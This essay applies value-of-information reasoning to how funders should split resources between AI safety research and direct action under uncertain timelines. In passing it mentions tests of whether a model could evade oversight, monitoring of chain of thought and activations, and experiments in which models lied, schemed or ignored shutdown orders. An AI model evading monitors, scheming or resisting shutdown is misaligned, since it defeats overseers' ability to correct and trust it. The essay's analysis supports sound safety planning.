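# Research or direct action when transformative AI may be near

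## What does more research buy, and what does it compete with?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Some company heads and researchers expect it within a few years, while others expect it around the middle of the century or later. People who want it to go well worry that AI systems will escape human control and that small groups will use AI to take power. They must divide limited money, staff and time between researching the problem and acting on what they already believe.

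A person's *timelines* are their probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive. "Short" timelines put most of the probability within the next few years. Forecasters more often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the whole range of human mental work. Because AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world, one could arrive without the other. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects them together. He said at Stanford in 2026 that AGI will have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed, a century of change in a decade, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

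Direct action is work meant to change outcomes itself, such as building safeguards, passing laws or funding programmes. Research here means work that aims to resolve an uncertainty so that somebody can choose better. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that when OpenAI released the model in September 2026, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Running those tests was research, because OpenAI learned something from them but the findings made nobody safer until someone used them. Building a better monitor and switching it on would be direct action. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named several candidates, including extending the monitoring of the model's "chain of thought" (the text in which it works through a problem before it answers) and monitoring its activations (the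 numbers inside the network as it runs).

Plenty of work is both research and direct action. An engineer who runs a prototype monitor for a month provides some protection and also learns how often the monitor fails. Direct work can also build capacity for later research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that work aimed at a near deadline creates a community of researchers who could turn to other problems if the deadline turns out to be further off. But the engineer can't spend that month on a different project, which might have taught more or protected more.

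### The value of information

What research buys, on the standard account, is a better choice. The value of information is the expected payoff of choosing after learning, minus the expected payoff of the best choice one could make now. In symbols:

Value of information = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[u(a) | s] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

Here *a* ranges over the available actions, *u(a)* is the payoff of an action, and *s* ranges over the findings the research might produce. In the first term, the chooser can pick a different action for each finding, while in the second they must pick a single action without knowing the finding.

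Suppose a funder can back one of two programmes. Programme A improves chain-of-thought monitoring, and it works only if future models keep writing out their reasoning in a form people can follow. We call this a type 1 world and give it a probability of 0.6. Programme B improves activation monitoring. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume, unrealistically, that it works only in a type 2 world, where models stop writing out their reasoning. A programme is worth 100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't.

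| Choice | Type 1 (probability 0.6) | Type 2 (probability 0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back A now | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Back B now | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Learn the type, then choose | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best choice now is A, which yields 60. A funder who knew the type would get 100 in either world. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 40, and no study of the question can be worth more.

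Health economists use this method to decide whether a new treatment needs another trial, but they calculate the same number differently. They multiply the probability that the current choice is wrong by the loss if it is wrong, and treat the result as an upper limit on research spending, as *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains. The funder who backs A has a 0.4 probability of being wrong and loses 100 if wrong, which again gives 40.

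There is a theorem behind all this. The philosopher Janina Hosiasson proved it in 1931, and it is better known from a 1967 paper by I. J. Good. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, states it as follows: if information is free, taking it before a decision never lowers the expected payoff, and very often raises it. Someone about to walk to the shops does better to check the forecast before deciding about the umbrella. (The result belongs to ordinary expected utility theory. As Pettigrew notes, things go differently on some rival theories of rational choice, including one that gives extra weight to risk.)

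That theorem depends heavily on the information being free. Checking the forecast takes seconds, but studying how AI models reason takes months of paid work, and the people who can do it could often be building the monitor instead.

### When information is worth having

A finding has value only if it could change the choice. People easily forget this test, and even a deep, open and fascinating question can fail it. If programme A were worth 100 in both types of world, the funder would back A whatever a study found, so the study would be worth nothing to that decision. A study's value also shrinks as the funder becomes more confident about which type of world they are in. At a probability of 0.95 for type 1, perfect knowledge is worth at most 5.

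The value of further research can depend heavily on the exact decision it would inform. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* evaluates a programme for new university students in Britain. It estimates that removing all uncertainty about whether to develop and implement the programme was worth at most £39 per student, or £18.3 million across one year's entrants. For the decision to roll the programme out, the maximum was £1.71 per student. Such a low figure means that further evidence would rarely have changed the decision, or that changing it would have brought little benefit.

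The information must also be reliable enough. Suppose a study identifies the true type with probability *q*, whichever type that is. A funder who follows its result can expect 100*q*. At *q* = 0.8 that is 80, so the study is worth 20, half the value of perfect knowledge. At *q* = 0.55 the study is worth nothing, even though it is right more often than not. If it points to type 2, the funder should still think type 1 is more likely, by about 55 to 45, and so should back A regardless. The study is useful only if *q* is above 0.6, the funder's initial confidence in type 1.

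The answer also has to arrive before the decision is made. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that yearly assessments of AI will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

Someone also has to use the research. If there is only an even chance that the funder reads the 80% reliable study and acts on it, the study's value falls from 20 to 10. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have long underused forecasts, in part because a bare forecast does not show how a decision would affect the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns very little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They propose asking conditional questions instead, such as how the forecast would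 change under a particular investment or agreement.

These conditions all concern the benefits of research, but research also uses resources that could have done something else. Suppose that payoffs grow in proportion to the money behind a programme, and that the 80% reliable study takes a quarter of the budget. The funder then puts the remaining three quarters behind whichever programme the study favours and expects a payoff of 0.75 × 80 = 60. Backing A immediately would have had the same expected payoff, so the study produces no net gain even though it is informative and the funder follows it.

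The health economists could estimate the effects and costs they needed, and so could calculate the value of reducing their uncertainty, but nobody has comparable numbers for the benefits of an AI law or a monitoring programme. *When To Find More Information*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who wrote a dissertation on the subject, describes the limits of the mathematics even in easier cases. It advises readers to skip the complex quantitative tools and spend five minutes on a few plain questions: what the decision is, what they don't know that matters to it, whether knowing would change their choice, how they could find out, and whether the answer is worth the resources needed to get it.

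In the discussion under the post, its author gives the example of someone who thinks they have a 50% chance of enjoying a career in finance. An internship would settle the question but take a summer. Fifteen minutes with someone in the field might move the odds to 90% or 10%, and at 10% there is no need for the internship. The formula is most useful for rough judgments like this. It will seldom give the value of a piece of AI research, but it can show that a project has no value for a given choice, or that a smaller one would do nearly as well.

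### How far apart the forecasts are

Whether there is time for more research before acting depends on when transformative AI will arrive, and people who follow AI closely give estimates that differ by decades.

Among the nearer forecasts, Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI would come within two to three years, having said three to five earlier in the year (Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). According to Fried, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had already reached AGI.

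Forecasts at the far end of the range put AGI much later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the year of AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

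These people are forecasting different events. The Decoder describes Legg's minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg's full AGI could also achieve exceptional feats, such as developing new scientific theories, and would follow three to six years later. Hassabis means something close to Legg's full AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One might test such a system by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. So the two DeepMind founders' forecasts are some years apart, even though their numbers look almost alike.

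The panel's milestone is broader still. It requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could do most of the world's office work and still miss this milestone because it fell short in a few occupations or cost too much to run.

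The panel's other answers suggest that its members distinguish AGI from transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture by 2040, even though the group's median date for AGI is 2050. The 2050 figure is not the panel's date for transformative AI.

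Wording alone can move a forecast a long way. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. This figure is unrelated to the superforecasters' 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, the median was 2116. A casual reader might take these two milestones for one, though the forecasts are 69 years apart. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

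The recent record gives some reason to lean earlier than the panel. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and experts had done better but were still too slow. Company leaders had expected progress slightly too soon, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The panel's own forecasts are an example of underestimation. Its median forecasts for the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours of human work. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. Still, a good score over 18 months is weak evidence about 2050, and applying the leaders' range of delays to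 Hassabis's two to three years would give anything from two to nine years.

The spread matters because different dates favour different actions. Forethought compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans for cutting risk with existing techniques look most valuable if the date is 2027. Outreach to high-school students and support for candidates in junior political offices need a decade or two to produce benefits. For a funder choosing between these two kinds of project, the date matters in the way the type of world did for programmes A and B, and a better forecast could be worth a good deal. But Forethought also notes that many strategies are beneficial across a range of dates, and a funder who would back the same project in all three worlds does not need to know which is coming.

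## Why does an answer lose value when it arrives after the decision?

The funder in the monitoring example could gain up to 40 by learning the type of world, but only if the answer arrives before it chooses a programme. Suppose the study takes three years and the funder's chance to choose ends on a date nobody knows, perhaps because developers settle on one kind of monitor for the next generation of models and can't easily fit another afterwards. The *decision deadline* is the last date on which the funder can usefully make or change its choice.

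### The chance of arriving in time

Let *p* be the probability that the study reports before the deadline. If it does, the funder backs the right programme and gets 100. If it doesn't, the funder backs A at the last moment on present beliefs and expects 60. When waiting costs nothing, that gives:

Expected payoff of studying first = 100*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 + 40*p*

The study is therefore worth 40*p*. Calculating *p* requires a probability distribution for the deadline. The simplest is the exponential, which gives the choice the same chance of closing in each month that it is still open. If the deadline is on average *m* years away, the chance that the choice is still open after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*). For the three-year study, *p* is about 0.55 when the mean is five years and 0.22 when it is two, so the study is worth about 22 in the first case and 9 in the second, even though it is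 equally accurate in both.

The method works with any distribution, which matters because nobody's beliefs about when AI will arrive are exactly exponential. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies it to writing a book. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so the project keeps 80% of its value. With the exponential deadlines above, the same book would keep 37% of its value if the mean were five years and 8% if it were two.

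Ord also warns against planning around a single date, using a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's median year is 2030, but the forecast implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance during the next. Research finished at the end of this term would therefore have a 72% chance of being in time, and research finished four years later would have a 37% chance. A planner who looked only at the median would treat the first project as certain to be in time and the second as certain to be late.

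The formula generously assumes that the funder can still back A just before the choice closes, but an exponential deadline comes without warning. If the choice closes while the funder is waiting, the payoff is zero, so studying first yields only 100*p*, which is 55 or 22. Both are worse than the 60 from backing A immediately, even though waiting itself carries no penalty. A funder can count on a last-minute choice only when the deadline is known in advance, as the date of a vote usually is.

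### What waiting costs

Waiting usually reduces the value of acting even when the answer comes in time, because a monitor that starts work in three years catches nothing until then. Suppose the delay shrinks every payoff by 20%. If we assume again that the funder has warning, studying first yields 0.8 × (60 + 40*p*), which is about 66 when the mean deadline is five years and 55 when it is two. Acting now yields 60, so the study is worth waiting for only with the five-year deadline.

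The two options have the same expected value when *p* is 0.375, which corresponds to a mean deadline of just over three years. A funder who thought means of two and five years equally likely would be almost indifferent, expecting 60.4 from waiting. People who agree about the programmes, the study and the losses from delay can still disagree about whether to wait if their timelines differ.

Toxicologists face the same problem, since people are still exposed to a chemical while its tests run. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, define the "expected value of delayed sample information" as a test's value minus the losses incurred while the regulator waits for it. They compare a rough one-year test with a more precise five-year test for a hypothetical chemical in a population of 350 million. One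 of their imagined regulators weighs health benefits against the cost of controls, and on present evidence would cut exposure by 73%. Compared with acting at once, waiting for the rough test leaves society about $7 billion better off, while waiting for the precise test leaves it $2.3 billion worse off. The inputs are invented, so the dollar figures mean little by themselves, but they show that a more precise test can be worse than no test if it takes too long.

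### Acting while the study runs

The funder can also back A now, run the study alongside it, and switch to B if the study shows in time that the world is type 2. In a type 1 world, A yields 100. In a type 2 world, the study finishes in time with probability *p*, in which case B starts three years late and yields 80. The expected payoff is 60 + 0.4 × *p* × 80, or 60 + 32*p*.

| Choice | Mean deadline five years | Mean deadline two years |
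|---|---|---|
| Back A now, no study | 60 | 60 |
| Study first, waiting free | 82 | 69 |
| Study first, waiting costs 20% | 66 | 55 |
| Back A now and study alongside | 78 | 67 |

When waiting loses value, doing both beats studying first by 12 in each column, because the study doesn't delay A in the cases where A works. Doing both also protects the funder against a deadline that comes without warning.

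These figures exclude the cost of the study. If payoffs again scale with the budget, the study must take less than about 23% of the budget in the first column, or 11% in the second, for doing both to beat backing A alone. The figures also assume that the funder can move everything from A to B. If the money and staff can't be moved, the finding changes nothing, and in the five-year case the funder would have done better to wait.

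Health economists distinguish "approval with research", in which patients get a treatment while a trial continues, from "only in research", in which the approval decision waits for the trial. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* counts the health benefits that patients forgo during the wait as a cost of the research. It also notes that further data are worth less after approval if reversing the approval is costly. Withholding approval can be right when the upfront costs are large and irrecoverable, according to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, or when approval would make further data harder to collect. Monitors could create a similar problem with data collection. If every developer installed programme A's monitor, no developer would be left to show how models behave without it.

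### From a finding to a changed decision

A study's value depends on when people act on its results, not when it is finished. Hagiwara and colleagues add together the time to run a test, reach a decision and carry it out, and they allow two years for the last step alone. If the funder in the monitoring example needs one more year to read the study, argue about it and move the money, *p* falls from 0.55 to 0.45, or from 0.22 to 0.14. The study is then worth 18 or 5.

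A finding is also worth less when the decision it improves will not stay in force for long. Li, Uyei and colleagues (2018), in *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, studied whether to run another trial of a programme to reduce heavy drinking among people with HIV in East Africa. Removing all uncertainty was worth at most $14.8 million if the programme would run for 20 years, $5.8 million for ten and $3.4 million for five. The ten- and five-year figures apply only if policymakers will pay far more for a year of healthy life than the range recommended for the region. A shorter programme costs more per healthy year gained, and within that range no plausible trial result would have justified adopting the programme for ten years or five, so the information was worth nothing.

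Most research also serves several decisions. Suppose the 40 points of value are spread equally over four decisions due in one, two, four and ten years. A three-year study would be in time for only the last two, so it is worth 20 points. An estimate based only on the first deadline would be zero, and one based on the average deadline, a little over four years, would be the full 40.

### Which decisions close first

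A decision may have to be made years before the event it concerns. Sarma and colleagues give the example of help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The government can wait for job losses before it pays out, but enhanced unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years of legislative and administrative work to set up. Legislators need research on how to design these measures before that work begins.

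Decisions about dangerous capabilities have to be made before commercial release. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help design pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, so it has to be evaluated before deployment. Some choices have to be made even earlier, before training starts. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest training runs at $100 million to $1 billion, and a company that has spent that much will seldom start over when someone finds a better way to keep a model's reasoning readable. After release, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights (the numbers that make up the model) that people have already downloaded.

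Appointments and precedents are easier to overlook. A government that appoints the head of an AI agency for a fixed term has also chosen who will make many smaller decisions during that term. Precedents often have no announced deadline. The first court ruling on who pays for damage by an AI agent can guide later rulings, and the first safety report that a regulator accepts can guide later reports. Researchers may not notice such a choice until it has been made. *Which questions can't we punt* favours research on the first part of the AI transition, even over questions that seem more important in the end, because choices like these come early.

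### Findings about systems that developers have replaced

A study finished on time can still be out of date if the decision concerns newer systems than the ones the researchers examined. For example, the funder's researchers might establish that 2026 models write out their reasoning in readable form, but 2029 models might not.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) compared the publication dates of medical studies with the release dates of the newest models they named. The average gap grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. The median randomised trial evaluated a model that was 21 months old by publication, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review).

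Trials seem to lag mainly because many of them evaluate discontinued model families, rather than because careful trials are slow. Of the trials, 62% had evaluated a discontinued family, against 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials lagged no further behind than other designs. Only 22 trials used such a family, so slowness may play some part. Researchers could avoid much of the lag by picking the newest model when they register a trial, or by designing the trial so that they can swap the model.

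The pattern extends beyond medicine. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among those whose models could be scored, the median paper tested models well behind the best public model at the time. The gap was somewhat larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was widening. It was about a third as large in the minority of papers that stated when the testing took place, so estimated dates may account for part of the overall figure. Any delay in publication adds to the gap.

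A finding can remain useful after the model it studied is outdated. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, observes that a 500-day-old study can remain authoritative about a past intervention, while a 20-day-old benchmark result can already mislead if its conclusion is about "AI" in general. Claims about what current systems can or can't do age fastest. An explanation of why a kind of monitor fails may last much longer, though even safety knowledge can lose value as capabilities grow, a possibility that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) allows for.

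The study's value to the funder also depends on the probability that its finding still holds for the models that matter. If that probability is 70%, and the funder can tell when the finding no longer holds, the three-year study is worth about 15 or 6 instead of 22 or 9. A funder who can't tell may do worse, by switching to B because of a finding that is no longer true.

### Early, rough answers

When the deadline is near, a quick rough study can be worth more than a slow perfect one. Suppose the 80% reliable study, worth 20 if it comes in time, takes one year instead of three, and waiting does no harm in itself. If the mean deadline is five years, the rough study is worth about 16 and the perfect three-year study about 22, so the funder should prefer the perfect one. If the mean deadline is two years, the values are about 12 and 9, and the funder should prefer the rough one. A study that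 reports a rough result after a year and continues if the choice is still open may be better than either.

Hagiwara and colleagues found a similar reversal with a regulator who acts only when confident that a chemical's risk exceeds a set level. If results were instant, the precise test would be worth $36.7 billion and the rough one $31.4 billion. After they counted the delay, the precise test's value fell to $23.1 billion and the rough one's to $28.9 billion. When the regulator started with less uncertainty about toxicity, the precise test was worth more even though it took four years longer, because the rough test could add little to what the regulator already knew.

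The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has applied this framework to methods it might use. Its *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compares an assessment that uses a five-day animal study and takes less than a year with the traditional process, which is built on a two-year rodent study. The quick method was preferable in most of the scenarios, mainly because regulators could act sooner. The agency was assessing its own product, but it also reports that the quick method's results agree closely with those of traditional studies, and speed would matter much less if they didn't.

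### When a late answer still has value

The calculations so far treat a study that misses the deadline as worthless, which understates its value if mistakes are partly reversible. Suppose a funder who backed A in a type 2 world can still switch to B after the deadline and get half of B's payoff. A late study is then worth 0.4 × 50 = 20. If waiting itself causes no loss, the three-year study's total value rises from 22 to 31 when the mean deadline is five years, and from 9 to 24 when it is two. Reversibility matters more when the deadline is near because the study is then more likely to be late.

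A late finding can also inform the next choice. The funder who picked a programme this year will pick others, and a legislature that has passed one AI law may amend it. The finding keeps its value only to the extent that the later decision resembles the first, and only if the first did not settle the matter permanently.

The deadline may also be further away than people feared. Forethought notes that if AGI comes in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, the world gets another eight to 18 years of progress in fields that might help. Slow projects may still need to start before the long timeline is confirmed, because a ten-year project that starts in 2030 will miss a 2035 deadline it could have met by starting earlier. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, since a person's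 best option is often several times better than their second best.

Unfinished research may be useful too, if later AI systems can continue it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people will direct those systems better in fields where they have already cleared up some of the confusion. On this view, partial progress before AI takes over the research can be valuable even in work that humans alone would need decades to make practical. The post applies this mainly to theoretical subjects such as decision theory, and less to monitoring and control. If an AI completed the funder's study after the deadline, the answer would still come too late to inform the choice between two monitors.

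## Does a near deadline favour acting on what is believed now?

The funder choosing between two monitors could put numbers on its options. People who urge others to stop researching and start acting mostly argue in words, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The deadline for the important decisions is near.
2. The open questions take a long time to answer.
3. Current beliefs already pick out some actions that are better than doing nothing.
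4. Those actions do not cost more than they gain.

Therefore people should act on what they believe now. The first two premises imply that research will come too late, and the last two imply that there is something worth doing without it. If only the first two are true, people have little time and nothing useful to do with it. Acting is good if only the last two are true, but research might be better.

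### Ord's account of early and late work

The idea that how near a deadline is should change what people work on predates the current urgency. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked when people should do different kinds of work to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.

One reason to work later is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would reduce it. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may then discover that AI was not the largest risk, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more.

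Four considerations favour working earlier:

- **Course setting** means working out which direction a field should take and turning it that way. If a movement is training specialists when it needs generalists, it wastes fewer years by switching sooner.
- **Self-improvement** covers lasting gains in ability that cost little to maintain, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation.
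- **Growth** increases the labour available later. Ord thought that an early hour spent on recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.
- **Serial depth** matters when work has stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so that extra people can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this one, because the examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

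Ord guessed, without a model, that specific research done in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, while growth, such as recruitment, or course setting could produce ten times as much value. If both guesses use the same baseline, an hour of recruitment in 2014 could have been worth more than a hundred hours of research on a particular safeguard.

Ord made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the subject, or give a movement something to gather around. He counted this work as course setting or growth. A reader replied in 2014 that these exceptions cover a lot of research, since people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only talk about research attract others who only talk about it.

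The discussion reopened on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026 with the question of whether the movement should have put more into community growth over the past decade and less into research. One respondent leaned towards yes, because they thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. A few comments can't settle whether Ord's advice was right, and nobody there tried to measure it.

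All of this assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. Ord based that on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. In the 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. The milestones differ, but the dates are close, and 12 years have passed since the earlier estimate. A planner who accepts Ord's current median has about 12 years left.

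### What changes as the date approaches

It is easier to see what work will be useful when the deadline is near. In 2014 a safety researcher had to guess what kind of system would need safeguards, because large language models did not yet exist. An engineer who builds a monitor in 2026 can test it on the models it is meant for. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects it to come from much the same companies and technologies as today's. Work aimed at later dates is still hard to direct, and Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* argues that such research has to speculate about conditions quite unlike the present.

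A near deadline leaves less time for growth to compound. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If the results of an hour spent on recruitment grow at that rate, the hour becomes roughly 17 to 800 hours after 30 years, but only 1.3 to 2 hours after three. Even at 25% a year, Ord's hundredfold return would take about 21 years.

A near deadline also makes course setting less valuable. Suppose a group's work is worth 60 points a year in its present direction and 100 in the best one. The group can stop for a year to look for the best direction, with an even chance of finding it, so its work afterwards is worth an expected 80 points a year. With 30 years left, carrying on yields 1,800 points and stopping yields an expected 29 × 80 = 2,320. With three years left, carrying on yields 180 and stopping yields an expected 160. Stopping is better only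 if the group has more than four years left.

A near deadline can strengthen or weaken the case for starting research whose stages must be done in order. A project that takes four years has to start within a year to meet a deadline five years away, but if the deadline is three years away, humans can't finish it in time. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* guesses that short timelines make slow foundational work about a tenth as useful, even if later AI systems can continue it. Ord applied the same discount to specific research when the deadline was far away. Neither figure has much support.

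In Ord's framework, a near deadline favours direct work, but Ord used that term more broadly than people who contrast research with action. It includes specialist research on a particular risk. Studying why activation monitors fail and building one both become more valuable as the date approaches, because people can see what they are aiming at. Recruitment, training and broad strategy become less valuable by comparison. The framework therefore supports a shift towards specific work when time is short, but it leaves open how much of that work should be research.

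### How near the deadline has to be

Nobody can be confident in the first premise, that the deadline is near. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred. But waiting to find out is a poor plan. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that the uncertainty is unlikely to clear until events are under way, when there will be time only for crude, hurried responses.

The argument still works if there is only a substantial chance of a near deadline, but it then supports a weaker conclusion. A one-in-five chance that research will come too late is a reason to put some effort into acting now, but not all of it. Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for an early date, while people who already work on AI risk may have moved from preparing for one to betting on it.

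Another reason to do direct work early applies even if the deadline is not near. Ord expects AI safety and governance to receive more attention later, so a person who works on them now adds more than the same person would in ten years. Ord says that in some cases this matters more than the chance that the work will finish too late.

The answer also depends on who is deciding. Forethought estimates that, if AI systems don't seize control, the future is worth 30–50% more if AI automates AI research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. Someone who thinks the two dates equally likely should therefore focus on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 30–50% more in that case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. Forethought calls its note rough, and the percentages depend on guesses about politics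 decades ahead.

### Are the open questions too slow to answer?

In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens (2025) argues for the second premise about one group of questions. The essay considers what could still go badly wrong if developers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. It lists eight problems, including misuse, permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of animals and of AI systems, and moral error. People have written research agendas for many of these problems, but Dickens argues that conventional research will not solve them if transformative AI comes within a decade.

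Dickens gives two reasons. The first is that researchers can't tell how far they have come on problems like these or how much is left, and philosophers have made very little progress on comparable questions in 300 years. The second is that there are several problems, and failure on any one could be catastrophic, but most lines of research address only one.

A simple calculation illustrates the second reason. If each of the eight problems had an 80% chance of being solved, independently of the others, the chance of solving all eight would be about 17%. But the research might still be worthwhile, because raising the chance for one problem from 80% to 90% would lift the overall figure to about 19%. A project is worth funding if it improves the odds by more than the same money would elsewhere, even if it doesn't solve everything.

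Dickens proposes four alternatives:

- **Research on what to research.** People could look for approaches that would help with all the problems at once. The returns diminish quickly, because at some point somebody has to choose a plan and follow it.
- **A pause in frontier AI development.** AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but Dickens thinks they mostly ignore the other problems, which strengthens the case for a pause. On the other hand, most people don't care much about wild animals or AI welfare either, and an aligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might handle these questions better than humans with extra time.
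- **Human-level AI first.** Developers could build AI assistants, use them on the problems, and hold off on superintelligence. This probably still requires a pause before AI research starts to run away. Dickens also expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy.
- **Steering superintelligence towards solving the problems.** An AI that worked out the right ethics would also have to act on it. Training one is hard because nobody can reliably grade philosophy at the highest level: experts can rank Kant above an undergraduate, but perhaps not above Hume. Dickens knew of nobody working on this full-time, and companies would have to adopt whatever such a person came up with.

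Dickens prefers a pause, while doubting that it is achievable or would even help, because the other options look worse.

In a critical comment in March 2026, a reader called calebp asked why human-level AI would fail at problems that humans could solve, and argued that a superintelligence worthy of the name would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are now. The commenter also argued that pausing at human level would reduce the risk of misalignment, because people would have much stronger evidence about whether they could control such systems. He or she agreed that the field has many researchers and too few people doing other things, but thought that many of the alternatives readers might have in mind are probably not very useful either.

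Another reply came from someone researching how AI might concentrate wealth and power. They wanted a global pause but didn't know how they could help bring one about, whereas they could see steps that might help with the problem they were researching. That is a sound reason for one person to continue their research even if Dickens is right about the field.

The list also mixes very different kinds of questions. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, one reader objected that most of the problems look solvable, apart from moral error and the philosophy of AI welfare, and that several are matters of governance. This seems right. Slow progress in philosophy over three centuries is weak evidence about how hard it is to design unemployment insurance. The second premise holds for only some of the questions, so it can't support a general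 rule against research.

In *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, Dickens also recommends acting on one of these problems with what people already know, by lobbying developers to test models for their treatment of animals during the later stages of training. Dickens reports that some leading companies are receptive. People can lobby for these tests without first settling the open questions in moral philosophy.

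### Do current beliefs pick out good actions?

The third premise requires much less than a complete strategy. It needs only some measures whose benefits survive most answers to the open questions.

Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy in Washington, argues in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) that a company should have to get a second opinion, for example from an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before it deploys a billion-dollar model. His reason is that executives collect much of the gain from an early release and bear little of the harm, so without this requirement they will check too little. That reasoning is the same whether superintelligence arrives in 2027, 2037 or 2047, so the decision to require a second opinion needn't wait for a better forecast.

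Green-Lowe also recounts that in 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a funder, saw no consensus on whether speeding up AI was good or bad, but by 2023 tentatively thought some policies would improve the odds of a good outcome. Green-Lowe thinks even that view is now too cautious, and cites experiments in which AI models sometimes lied, schemed or ignored orders to shut down. Those experiments are good evidence of danger but weaker evidence that a particular rule would reduce it, and Green-Lowe moves from the first claim to the second rather quickly.

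*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, makes a similar case by pointing to measures that companies know about but don't use. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of its rivals would score 59%. Companies could therefore improve a lot without new ideas, but the best existing practices combined would still fall 41 points short of a full score.

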